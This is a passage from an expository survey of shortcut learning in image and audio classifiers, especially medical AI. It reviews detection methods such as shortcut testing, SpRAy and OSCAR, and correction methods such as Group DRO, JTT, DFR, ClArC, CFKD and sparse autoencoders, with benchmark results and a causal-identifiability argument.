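Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore varied how much information about age the model carried. They trained networks to detect effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and added a second output that predicted age. They multiplied the training signal from this second output by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushed the network to keep information about age, and a negative one pushed it to discard that information. They used 25 factors with five random seeds each,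 which produced 125 models.

For each model, they froze the internal features and trained a linear predictor of age on them. Its average error measured how much age information remained. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, a network trained only to predict age gave 6.4, and the ordinary effusion models gave about 11.9. They also measured how strongly each model's error rates changed with the patient's age, which they used as a measure of unfairness. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the two measures:

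| Training data | Average age gap between sick and healthy | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced by age | about zero | 0.116 | 0.22 |

A larger age error means that the model kept less information about age, so a negative correlation means that models with more age information were less fair. The test results changed as they should when Brown and colleagues strengthened or removed the link between age and disease.

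The same experiment showed that the presence of age information in a model is weak evidence that the model uses age as a shortcut. Among models with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age when the training data was balanced, and by 47% when it was biased.

Brown and colleagues also tested a skin model whose performance at identifying acne varied with age. The correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.075), and they concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the main cause. However, they counted a correlation of −0.224 as evidence of a shortcut in another analysis. With roughly a hundred models in each analysis, the two correlations are statistically indistinguishable, so the acne result is better described as inconclusive.

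They also define a shortcut more narrowly than the definition used so far, counting an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. In a model that detected enlarged hearts, unfairness rose with the amount of information about race, and some fairer versions were just as accurate. For effusion, removing age information made the models slightly fairer but also less accurate, so whether the effect of age counts as a shortcut depends on whether one considers the lost accuracy considerable.

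The method needs labels for the attribute, enough patients in every subgroup, and an intervention that actually varies the information over a wide range. It tests a family of models trained the same way and doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does in any one of them.

### Comparing heatmaps from three models

An attribution map, or heatmap, scores each part of an image by its contribution to a model's output. OSCAR, a method Achara and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares heatmaps from three models. The first is the model under test. The second was trained for the same task on data balanced by the attribute suspected of being a shortcut, such as the patient's sex. The third predicts that attribute.

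OSCAR divides every image into the same regions and ranks them by their average heatmap score. It then takes each region's median rank over all the test images, which gives one list of ranks per model. The tested model and the attribute model might agree simply because both depend on the middle of the picture, so OSCAR first removes whatever the balanced model's ranks can predict. If e_T and e_A are the parts of the two lists that remain, the score is

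ρ = corr(e_T, e_A).

A score near 1 means that the tested model departs from the balanced one in the same regions that matter for predicting the attribute.

The scores were 0.85–0.97 for the celebrity photographs, 0.76–0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans, but these were easy cases. In the photographs, for example, hair colour and gender matched in 99.5% of the training images, so the tested model had almost the same training labels as the gender model. Achara and colleagues ran a better check by adding exceptions to the training images. As the share of exceptions rose to 40%, the score generally fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the photographs. A simple predictor could still recover gender from the photograph models almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97 even after balanced training.

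Achara and colleagues then used the maps to alter the hair-colour network, turning down the internal signals from regions linked to gender and adjusting those linked to the task. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffled maps left it at 21.1% on average. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the improvement depended on where the network was changed. On chest X-rays, the same procedure raised one network's worst-group accuracy by about four points and lowered another's by about one. Achara and colleagues suggest that the signs of effusion vary too much in position for one fixed map to work well.

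OSCAR depends on roughly aligned images and on heatmaps that reflect what the model uses. It also compares image locations, so it may not distinguish features that occupy the same pixels, such as hair length and hair colour.

One map for a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore make separate shortcut and task maps for each image. They sort these maps into eight recurring patterns, and an image can combine several. In one pattern from the celebrity photographs, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical images; nine of the ten showed men and eight showed blond hair. They also estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half by risk of error. Across five datasets, the riskiest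 20% of images contained well over 20% of the errors.

The method can separate several shortcuts, but it still needs labels for a named attribute. Accuracy usually fell more when the researchers covered the regions in their task maps than when they covered random regions. Covering the shortcut regions often left accuracy unchanged and had inconsistent effects on the gap between groups. The researchers caution that covering regions can create unfamiliar images, so these tests are not conclusive.

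### Clustering heatmaps without a named cue

A developer who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut could look through individual heatmaps, but these can fail to reveal one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that a model that relies on a tag may produce a sensible heatmap for an image that has no tag. In the horse collection, about four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag.

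Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the heatmaps into a few groups so that a person doesn't have to inspect every heatmap.

1. **Make a heatmap for every image in a class.** SpRAy uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, they receive 2 and 1. The pixel scores at the end add up to the original output.

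2. **Shrink the heatmaps to one small size.** This speeds up the calculation and makes the comparison less sensitive to fine detail.

3. **Measure how similar each pair is.** Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the similarity of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ: sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²). Identical maps score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. The setting σ determines how quickly the score falls.

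4. **Look for separate clusters.** Put the similarities in a matrix S and each heatmap's total similarity in a diagonal matrix D, then compute the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S. The number of eigenvalues near zero indicates the number of well-separated clusters.

5. **Inspect the clusters.** A person looks at typical images from each one and decides whether the pattern is legitimate.

For example, suppose two heatmaps are centred on the lungs and two on the tag, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between pairs. If each map's similarity to itself is ignored, the eigenvalues of the normalized graph Laplacian are 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91. The jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, indicates two clusters.

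For the older horse classifier, SpRAy found four patterns. One centred on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and two on the source tag, which appeared in different positions in portrait and landscape pictures. SpRAy can't determine whether hurdles are a fair clue that a picture shows a horse.

SpRAy also found a shortcut that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They had padded the edges of the photographs because the neural network required square images. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the clusters suggested that the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the output, which confirmed this.

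*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) later made the clusters easier to examine by plotting them on a two-dimensional map. Delzer and Bender recommend heatmaps from deeper layers when two cues, such as texture and colour, cover the same pixels. They also report that SpRAy struggles with complex features and very rare exceptions. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises heatmaps over image segments instead, and reports finding shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images.

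### Grouping the errors

Another approach is to look for groups of examples on which the model makes unusually many errors. Methods such as GEORGE and Domino form these groups using the model's internal activations or a similar numerical representation, and Domino also describes each group in words. In the tagged scans, such a method might show that the model often misses pneumonia in untagged patients before anyone suspected the tag.

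Looking for shortcuts in a model's errors requires correct diagnoses and enough exceptions to the shortcut to produce errors. In the early COVID-19 datasets, the source of an image matched the label perfectly, so a network could use the source on every test image without making a mistake. Finding a group of errors also doesn't identify their cause. The later paper by Achara and colleagues notes that the failures might come from one shortcut, several, or a lack of evidence for the right answer.

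### Putting shortcuts into words

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method for producing a written list of the sounds a classifier relies on. The method divides each recording into 0.1-second segments, silences different combinations, and records how the classifier's output changes. Another model learns from these trials which segments matter most. The method then keeps the top 10% and silences the rest.

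Six audio-language models, which take audio as input and produce text, then describe what remains. A language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and proposes five recurring concepts that distinguish the class from the others. A concept stays on the list if at least three audio models support it.

To test the method, Bolaños and colleagues paired each of five target sounds with a second sound that often accompanies it. For each pair, they trained a classifier on recordings in which the target always came with its companion. They then tested the classifier with and without the companion to determine, independently of the method, whether it had learned the shortcut. The recall figures average performance on target and other recordings.

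| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Companion in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | none |

Removing the companion significantly reduced recall in every case except the dog and clock. The method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. Only one of the audio models had identified it as wind, so the vote used to filter out mistakes discarded the correct answer.

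The method never listed the companion sound for the dog classifier or for five others trained without the companions, so in that sense it raised no false alarms. But its list for one of those applause classifiers included "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". The researchers traced the beep to music that their silencing had cut short, and the explosion to a misidentified burst of clapping. A developer who didn't know the answer in advance would have had to investigate both.

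### Whether people can use heatmaps

Several of these methods depend on heatmaps, and the main evidence against relying on heatmaps comes from Adebayo and colleagues. They trained models to rely on a known cue (a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background) and trained others that ignored it. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. They then compared the models' heatmaps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

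When the image contained the tag, heatmaps from the bone-age models that relied on it scored 0.65–0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag, while heatmaps from the models that ignored it still scored 0.46–0.61. For the dog breeds, the scores were 0.71–0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73–0.81 for models that ignored it. A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

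Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for the faulty model was 4. With heatmaps it was 3, whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts. Participants rejected the model only when they knew about the possible shortcuts and also received scores from TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a model is to a concept someone has named in advance. Their median rating was 2.

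Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain more information than people can extract from them. They trained 100 models with each shortcut and 100 without it on simple computer-generated images. A separate classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of model by their heatmaps. On models not used in its training, it was right 72–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even when the image didn't contain the shortcut cue.

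They also criticised the similarity scale. In one of their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of 1 against the ideal map, so a high score may mean little. This weakens the earlier paper's numerical comparisons but not its study of people. The reply doesn't give developers a ready-made test, because the classifier learned from 140 models whose shortcuts the researchers already knew. A hospital usually has one model and wants to know whether that model has a shortcut.

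Heatmaps are still useful for choosing what to edit. They revealed both the source tag and the aeroplane padding, though in each case the edit gave stronger evidence.

### False alarms and clean results

Running more tests can produce more false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* combines more than 20 detectors, and its developers tested 12 of them on artificial data with no shortcut. Three raised a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms. On one collection of chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 detectors flagged the patient's sex as a possible shortcut. After the developers excluded the three unreliable detectors, only three to five of the remaining ten flagged it. Even a correct alarm from this toolkit mostly shows that the model carries information about sex, which the model may not use for diagnosis.

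If editing the tag doesn't change the model's prediction, the result is harder to interpret. The model may use other shortcuts, and it may still rely on the tag. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia if a scan has either the tag or the referral hospital's scanner signature. Erasing the tag from a referral hospital scan wouldn't change the diagnosis, because the signature would still be there. Adding the tag to a scan from the community hospital would expose the shortcut, so developers should test both edits.

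The scans she edits also limit what she can conclude. A model may use the tag only when the lungs are hard to read, and testing it on clear scans would not reveal this. She could also miss rare failures by chance. If she edits 300 randomly chosen scans and no diagnosis changes, the same edit could still change about 1% of diagnoses overall, since a model with that rate would pass such a test one time in 20. At a hospital that takes 100,000 similar scans a year, a 1% rate would affect 1,000 patients.

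## Correcting a model that relies on a shortcut

The most direct correction is to collect new scans in which the tag and the disease are unrelated, then retrain the model. Developers often can't do this and must build a better model from the scans they have and what they know about the tag.

In the 98/95 example, the model follows the tag whenever the two cues disagree, so a correction has to give the lung sign more weight than the tag. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives a similar trade-off for groups with normally distributed features. The worst group's error depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the spurious cue and with the core feature.

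### Changing what training rewards

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the goal as

min_θ max_g (average loss of model θ on the training examples in group g).

In the 98/95 example, ERM selects a tag-only classifier, while Group DRO would select a lung-only one because that classifier does better on its worst group. In practice, the Group DRO algorithm trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those with a high loss. It requires a group label for every training example.

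Group DRO can fail when the model memorises its training data, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on the hair-colour task, ERM and Group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group. Group DRO reached 86.7% with a strong penalty on large weights and 88.3% with early stopping instead. ERM reached only 37.8% with the same penalty and 25.0% with early stopping, so the improvement required both the Group DRO objective and a limit on memorisation.

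*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids labelling the groups in the training set. It first trains an ordinary model briefly and lists the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model, counting each of those examples several times. In the tagged scans, a first model that relied on the tag would get 200 scans wrong, 100 healthy ones with a tag and 100 with pneumonia and no tag. Counting each of these nine times would give all four groups equal weight.

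JTT lists the training examples that a first model gets wrong, then trains a second model that gives them more weight. The first model's training must stop early, because a model that has memorised the exceptions makes no errors to list. Mislabelled scans also end up on the list, so the second model gives them more weight too. Across four tasks, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Liu and colleagues still used group labels in the validation set, the held-out examples that developers use to compare settings and decide when to stop training.

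An independence penalty acts on the network's internal features. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use a label for the cue on each training example. They first weight each example by

P(label) · P(cue) / P(label and cue),

which makes the label and the cue independent in the weighted data. A healthy scan with a tag gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 5, and a pneumonia scan with a tag gets 0.56, so each of the four groups counts as 500 scans. They then penalise any difference between the distributions of internal features for images with and without the cue. Without the weights, this penalty would also push the network to discard information about the lungs, since 90% of tagged patients have pneumonia and only 10% of untagged patients do.

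### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) keeps the earlier layers and retrains the last one on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. DFR can work only if the network has already learned the core feature.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them to tell land birds from water birds, using images in which the background matched the bird 95% or 100% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% and 38.4% respectively. When they replaced the background with plain grey, the same networks scored 93.7% and 94.0%, almost as well as a network trained on balanced data. The networks could recognise the birds but gave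 the background too much weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the stacked pictures of digits and vehicles that Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. A network could misclassify every example where the two pictures conflicted and still contain enough information to classify the picture it had ignored. This did not hold for cars and trucks when the digit matched the label in every training image, because the network could then fit the training data using the digit alone, without learning the harder feature well.

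Later work qualifies the claim in the paper's title. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network may discard useful information before its last layer. They refit the classifier on features selected from all layers and report higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) measures how strongly individual neurons depend on a cue. It reports that networks only partly separate cues from other features, that the degree of separation varies with the architecture, and that existing corrections rest on incomplete assumptions.

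### Suppressing a direction inside the network

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods treat the cue as a direction in the network's internal signals. The developer takes images of one class, some with the cue and some without, and finds the direction v in which the two groups' signals differ. The images come from one class because mixing classes would make v point partly towards the disease as well.

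Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) replaces an image's signals a with

a − v(v·a) + v(v·z),

where v has length 1 and z is the average signal of the images without the cue. If a = (3, 5), z = (2, 1) and v is the second coordinate, the result is (3, 1). Every image now has the same value along v, so later layers can't use that direction to tell tagged scans from untagged ones. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) instead retrains the network with an added penalty, λ(∇f·v)², where ∇f·v is how quickly the output f changes as the signals move along v.

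Both versions need the cue and the core feature to lie in roughly perpendicular directions. If the directions overlap, suppressing the tag also removes some information about the lungs.

### Adding images that contradict the shortcut

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) changes the training data. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use a generative model to edit each image just enough to change the classifier's prediction. A teacher, either a human expert or another model, then checks whether the edit changed the true class.

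Suppose a classifier recognises smiles by the opacity of a watermark. The edited image may show the same unsmiling face with a darker watermark. The classifier now labels it "smiling". The teacher corrects the label to "not smiling", and the developer adds the image to the training set with that label. After many such additions, the watermark predicts the label less well, and the developer retrains the classifier.

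CFKD works even when the cue matches the label in every training image, because it creates the missing examples, in which the two don't match. Group DRO and DFR, by contrast, need real examples from every group. CFKD also has its own criterion for choosing a model, feedback accuracy, which is the share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class.

| Method | What it changes | Information it needs |
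|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training loss | group of every training and validation example |
| JTT | weights of training examples | groups in the validation set |
| DFR | last layer | groups for a balanced set |
| Independence penalty | internal features, through the loss | cue label for every training example |
| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | internal signals, or sensitivity to them | cue labels for a representative subset |
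| CFKD | training images | a teacher's verdict on each edit |

### Five corrections compared on small datasets

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD with very few exceptions to learn from. Sidney Bender is also one of the developers of CFKD. The study used five image tasks:

- **Squares:** the brightness of a small square decides the class, and the brightness of the background is the cue.
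- **Smiling:** the cue is the opacity of a watermark added to photographs of celebrities.
- **Blond:** the cue is the person's gender.
- **Camelyon17:** the classifier looks for breast cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals, and the cue is each hospital's colour cast.
- **Follicles:** the classifier judges the maturity of egg follicles from rats. The layers of cells around the egg decide the class, and the follicle's size is the cue.

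For the first four tasks, Delzer and Bender built two datasets of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the label in 98% of images (a correlation of 0.96). In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values of the cue and the other is split 98 to 2. They used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, so each rare group has eight training and two validation images. Follicles has 1,507 images and keeps its natural imbalance.

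On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected model correctly classified 97.5% of the validation images but only 1.8% of the test images in its worst group. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with true group labels supplied to the methods that need them.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | P-ClArC | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 4.8% |
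| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 34.1% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 23.0% |
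| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

Delzer and Bender mainly rank the methods by average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies. CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets by this measure and on four by worst-group accuracy. Averaged over the table's rows, CFKD scores 63.4%, RR-ClArC 60.5%, Group DRO 48.4%, P-ClArC 47.9% and DFR 35.8%, compared with 22.3% without correction. CFKD's lead over RR-ClArC is small, and the ranking on Follicles could depend on a single image, since that test set has only about 150.

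DFR scored low because Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on 32 images that the network had already trained on. DFR's developers recommend using data the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare without favouring DFR. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, DFR could use 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and it outperformed every other method on the worst group. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to models that had already memorised their training data, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

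CFKD had a different kind of advantage, because its teacher was an "oracle", a model that Delzer and Bender had trained on group-balanced data. The other methods had no access to such data, even indirectly, but they did receive true group labels, which CFKD doesn't use. The oracle also evaluated four edits for each of the 1,000 images, which would take a human expert about 11 hours at ten seconds per edit.

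On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the edited slides and found them plausible. Some edits changed the cells and others changed the colour. They couldn't find the fault, partly because nobody knows the correct label of an invented tissue slide.

The 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues supports CFKD but isn't independent evidence, since its CFKD scores for the symmetric datasets and Follicles are the same as those in the later study. Its DFR scores differ from the later study's by up to 9.4 points, which suggests how unstable results are with so few images. The paper also shows how much CFKD depends on the editing method. On symmetric Camelyon17, the method Bender and colleagues chose raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three alternatives left it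 unchanged or lowered it.

### Missing group labels and two validation images

Because a hospital would rarely have the true group labels, Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters images by their heatmaps. On Squares, these labels were nearly perfect. On symmetric Smiling, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. On Blond, where the cue is a person's gender and involves many facial features, SpRAy produced no usable labels.

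SpRAy sometimes found patterns other than the shortcuts the study was designed to correct, though these may have been real shortcuts too. Some Camelyon17 slides had a black bar across them, and in the symmetric dataset these slides all belonged to one class. SpRAy grouped them together and missed the colour cast. On Blond it often sorted the photographs by background colour. To get usable labels, Delzer and Bender had to draw the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, because automatic clustering almost never succeeded, and they already knew what cue to look for.

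Poor labels could make a correction harmful. On Follicles, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. On symmetric Squares, where the two sets of labels were almost identical, it scored 79.6% with true labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's. Slight label noise can't explain an improvement, so Delzer and Bender attribute such differences mostly to the way they had to select models.

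Most of these methods have settings, such as the layer to alter or the strength of a penalty. The developer tries many combinations and keeps the one that does best on the validation images. If a rare group has only two validation images, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on 30% of the group has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If she tries 100 combinations that all produce such models, and their errors are independent, about nine will get both images right. A better model that is right on 80% of the group has a 36% chance of getting at least one of them wrong.

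In the study, validation scores were sometimes a poor guide to choosing settings. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC performed best on the test data when it altered the sixth layer, but best on the validation images when it altered the first. On Follicles with SpRAy's labels, choosing a version of RR-ClArC by its validation score was about as good as choosing at random. Group DRO had fewer settings to tune and was more consistent, probably because a bad model had fewer chances to score well by luck.

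### Results on larger datasets

The simpler methods do much better with more data. The smallest training group has 1,387 images in the hair-colour dataset used by Sagawa and colleagues, compared with eight in the version used by Delzer and Bender. Group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3% on the full dataset, and from 38.2% to 39.4% on the small symmetric one.

More data doesn't remove the need for group labels when choosing a model. Gourabathina and colleagues ran JTT on the full hair-colour dataset without group labels, even in validation. Its worst-group accuracy was 48.3%, below the 57.6% they measured for ERM. The published figure with group labels in validation is 81.1%. On the bird images, JTT scores 71.2% without group labels and 86.7% with them in validation. JTT therefore saves the work of labelling groups in the training set, but most of its benefit on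 these tasks depends on someone having identified the cue.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested corrections on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. ERM had an average accuracy of 88.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.7%. With DFR without group labels, average accuracy was 9.5 points lower, at 79.1%, and worst-group accuracy was 34.1 points higher, at 75.8%. Much of that gain may have little to do with shortcuts, because retraining the classifier with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, which uses no information about a cue, raised worst-group accuracy to 74.6%.

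MARLA is a correction method that doesn't need group labels. It gives more weight to held-out examples on which the model assigned a low probability to the right answer, finds the few directions in which those examples vary most, and adjusts the output only along those directions. It scored 82.8% on the worst group of the hair-colour task and 75.3% on CheXpert. It depends on the errors being concentrated in a few directions, and it can't recover a core feature that the network never learned.

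Gourabathina and colleagues prove that for any division of the population into groups, there is at least one group whose omission makes Group DRO unhelpful or potentially harmful. Either the ordinary ERM model already does as well as possible on the remaining groups, or Group DRO could select a model that does worse than ERM on the omitted group. A developer who corrects for the tag could therefore make the model worse for patients with some other feature she never recorded.

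Large pretrained models leave less to correct. Bender and colleagues built classifiers for the symmetric Camelyon17 data on UNI, a model pretrained on tissue slides. With UNI's internal features left unchanged, CFKD raised average group accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2%. A small network trained from scratch improved more, from 55.3% to 78.7%, and ended up more accurate than the corrected UNI classifier.

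### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so switching off the neurons that respond to a cue can also destroy useful information. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these mixed signals. It is a small network that converts a model's internal signals into a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, and then reconstructs the original signals from that list. Its training loss is

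reconstruction error + λ · (sum of the absolute values in the list).

The second term pushes the autoencoder to describe each image with only a few active entries, called latents. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one recognisable feature.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues presented a correction based on this idea in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026). They use a small set of images labelled for the cue to calculate how strongly each latent correlates with the cue's presence. They then zero the 1% of latents with the highest correlations, reconstruct the signals and pass them to the original classifier without retraining it.

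One task was to recognise malignant skin lesions. Half of the benign training images showed a coloured bandage, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones did. With 25 labelled images per group, the autoencoder method raised the worst-group accuracy of a standard network, ResNet50, from 33.5% to 74.9%, while DFR with the same labels lowered it to 20.6%. The advantage disappeared with more labels. At 200 per group, DFR scored 73.0% and the autoencoder method 74.8%, a difference that could easily be chance with only 100 test images in each group.

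The method also reached 74.3% when all its labelled images were benign, because it only has to learn what a bandage looks like, and benign images can show that. This could help a hospital that has few malignant examples with a bandage.

Results were worse with an older network, AlexNet, on the bird images. With 200 labels per group, the autoencoder method raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 50.3%, while DFR reached 57.0% and retraining on equally sized groups reached 72.1%. Ahsan and colleagues suggest that the method works best when specific latents clearly encode the shortcut, which fits the finding that networks separate cues to different degrees.

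The choice of labelled images also affects which latents are selected. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a related rule for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The rule selects latents whose average activation is at least a set amount higher on training images with the cue than on those without it. In the tagged scans, the rule would also select latents for pneumonia, because most tagged patients have it. Ahsan and colleagues avoid this problem by using equal numbers of images from each group or images from a single class.

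For language models, researchers use a test in which a classifier has to identify a person's profession from text, but in training the profession goes with gender. They remove the latents most closely linked to gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares three accuracies on balanced data, which give the score

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data − accuracy before).

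If the three accuracies were 75%, 60% and 90%, the score would be 15/30 = 0.5. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses this test because an autoencoder can reconstruct signals accurately without separating them into useful features. Its modified training procedure beat the standard one at every sparsity level on Pythia 160M, a small language model.

### Where the causal knowledge comes from

All of these methods rely on the developer to identify the shortcut. In the 98/95 example, suppose the developer mistakenly labels the lung sign as the shortcut and forms groups from the lung sign and the diagnosis. A tag-only classifier is 98% accurate in every group, because the tag's errors are independent of the lung sign's. A lung-only classifier is 0% accurate in the groups where the lung sign points to the wrong diagnosis. Group DRO would therefore select the tag, which is the real shortcut.

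In CFKD, the edited image shows what the classifier's output depends on, and the teacher provides the knowledge of what the label depends on. Bender and colleagues tested how much the teacher's verdicts matter on a version of Squares with a weaker correlation of 0.6. The classifier improved when the teacher was an oracle, a human, or a program that knew where the core feature was in each image. A teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random reduced its accuracy to chance, so the extra images alone could not explain the improvement.

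A human teacher can work with far fewer edits than the oracle judged. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes three rounds of 100 edits each on the follicle images. Before the correction, edits that changed the classifier's answer mostly altered the follicle's size. Afterwards, they were aimed at removing the surrounding cells, which a biologist would look at. The experiment had no unbiased test data, so it doesn't show how much accuracy improved.

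Biologists already knew which cells define a growing follicle, but an expert may be unsure whether the classifier should use a feature such as the size of the heart's shadow in a pneumonia scan. If she wrongly rejects it, CFKD will train the classifier to ignore a useful sign. Feedback accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because it measures only how often the teacher accepts the edits.

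## Why passively collected data cannot show which feature is causal

When experts cannot say whether a feature causes a disease, even an unlimited number of records may not settle the question if nobody intervened to set any of the variables. Two hypothetical worlds show why.

In both worlds, half of all patients have a disease and half of all scans have a tag. In world A, patients fall ill first, and staff then tag the scans of 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. In world B, chance decides who gets a tag, and the tag somehow causes the disease, so that 90% of tagged patients fall ill and 10% of untagged ones. For every 1,000 patients, both worlds produce the same table:

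| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 450 | 50 |
| No tag | 50 | 450 |

Now someone adds the tag to every scan. In world A, this has no effect on anyone's health, so P(disease | do(tag)) is 50%. In world B, it is 90%. Ten million more records would not distinguish the two worlds, because both imply the same proportions at any sample size. Thomas (2025) summarizes the standard argument in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*: a formula that used only the table would have to give two different answers for the same input.

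A model trained on the table would be the same in both worlds, so we can't find out which world we are in by editing its inputs either. World B is absurd when the feature is a tag, but if the feature is an enlarged heart, both causal directions are plausible.

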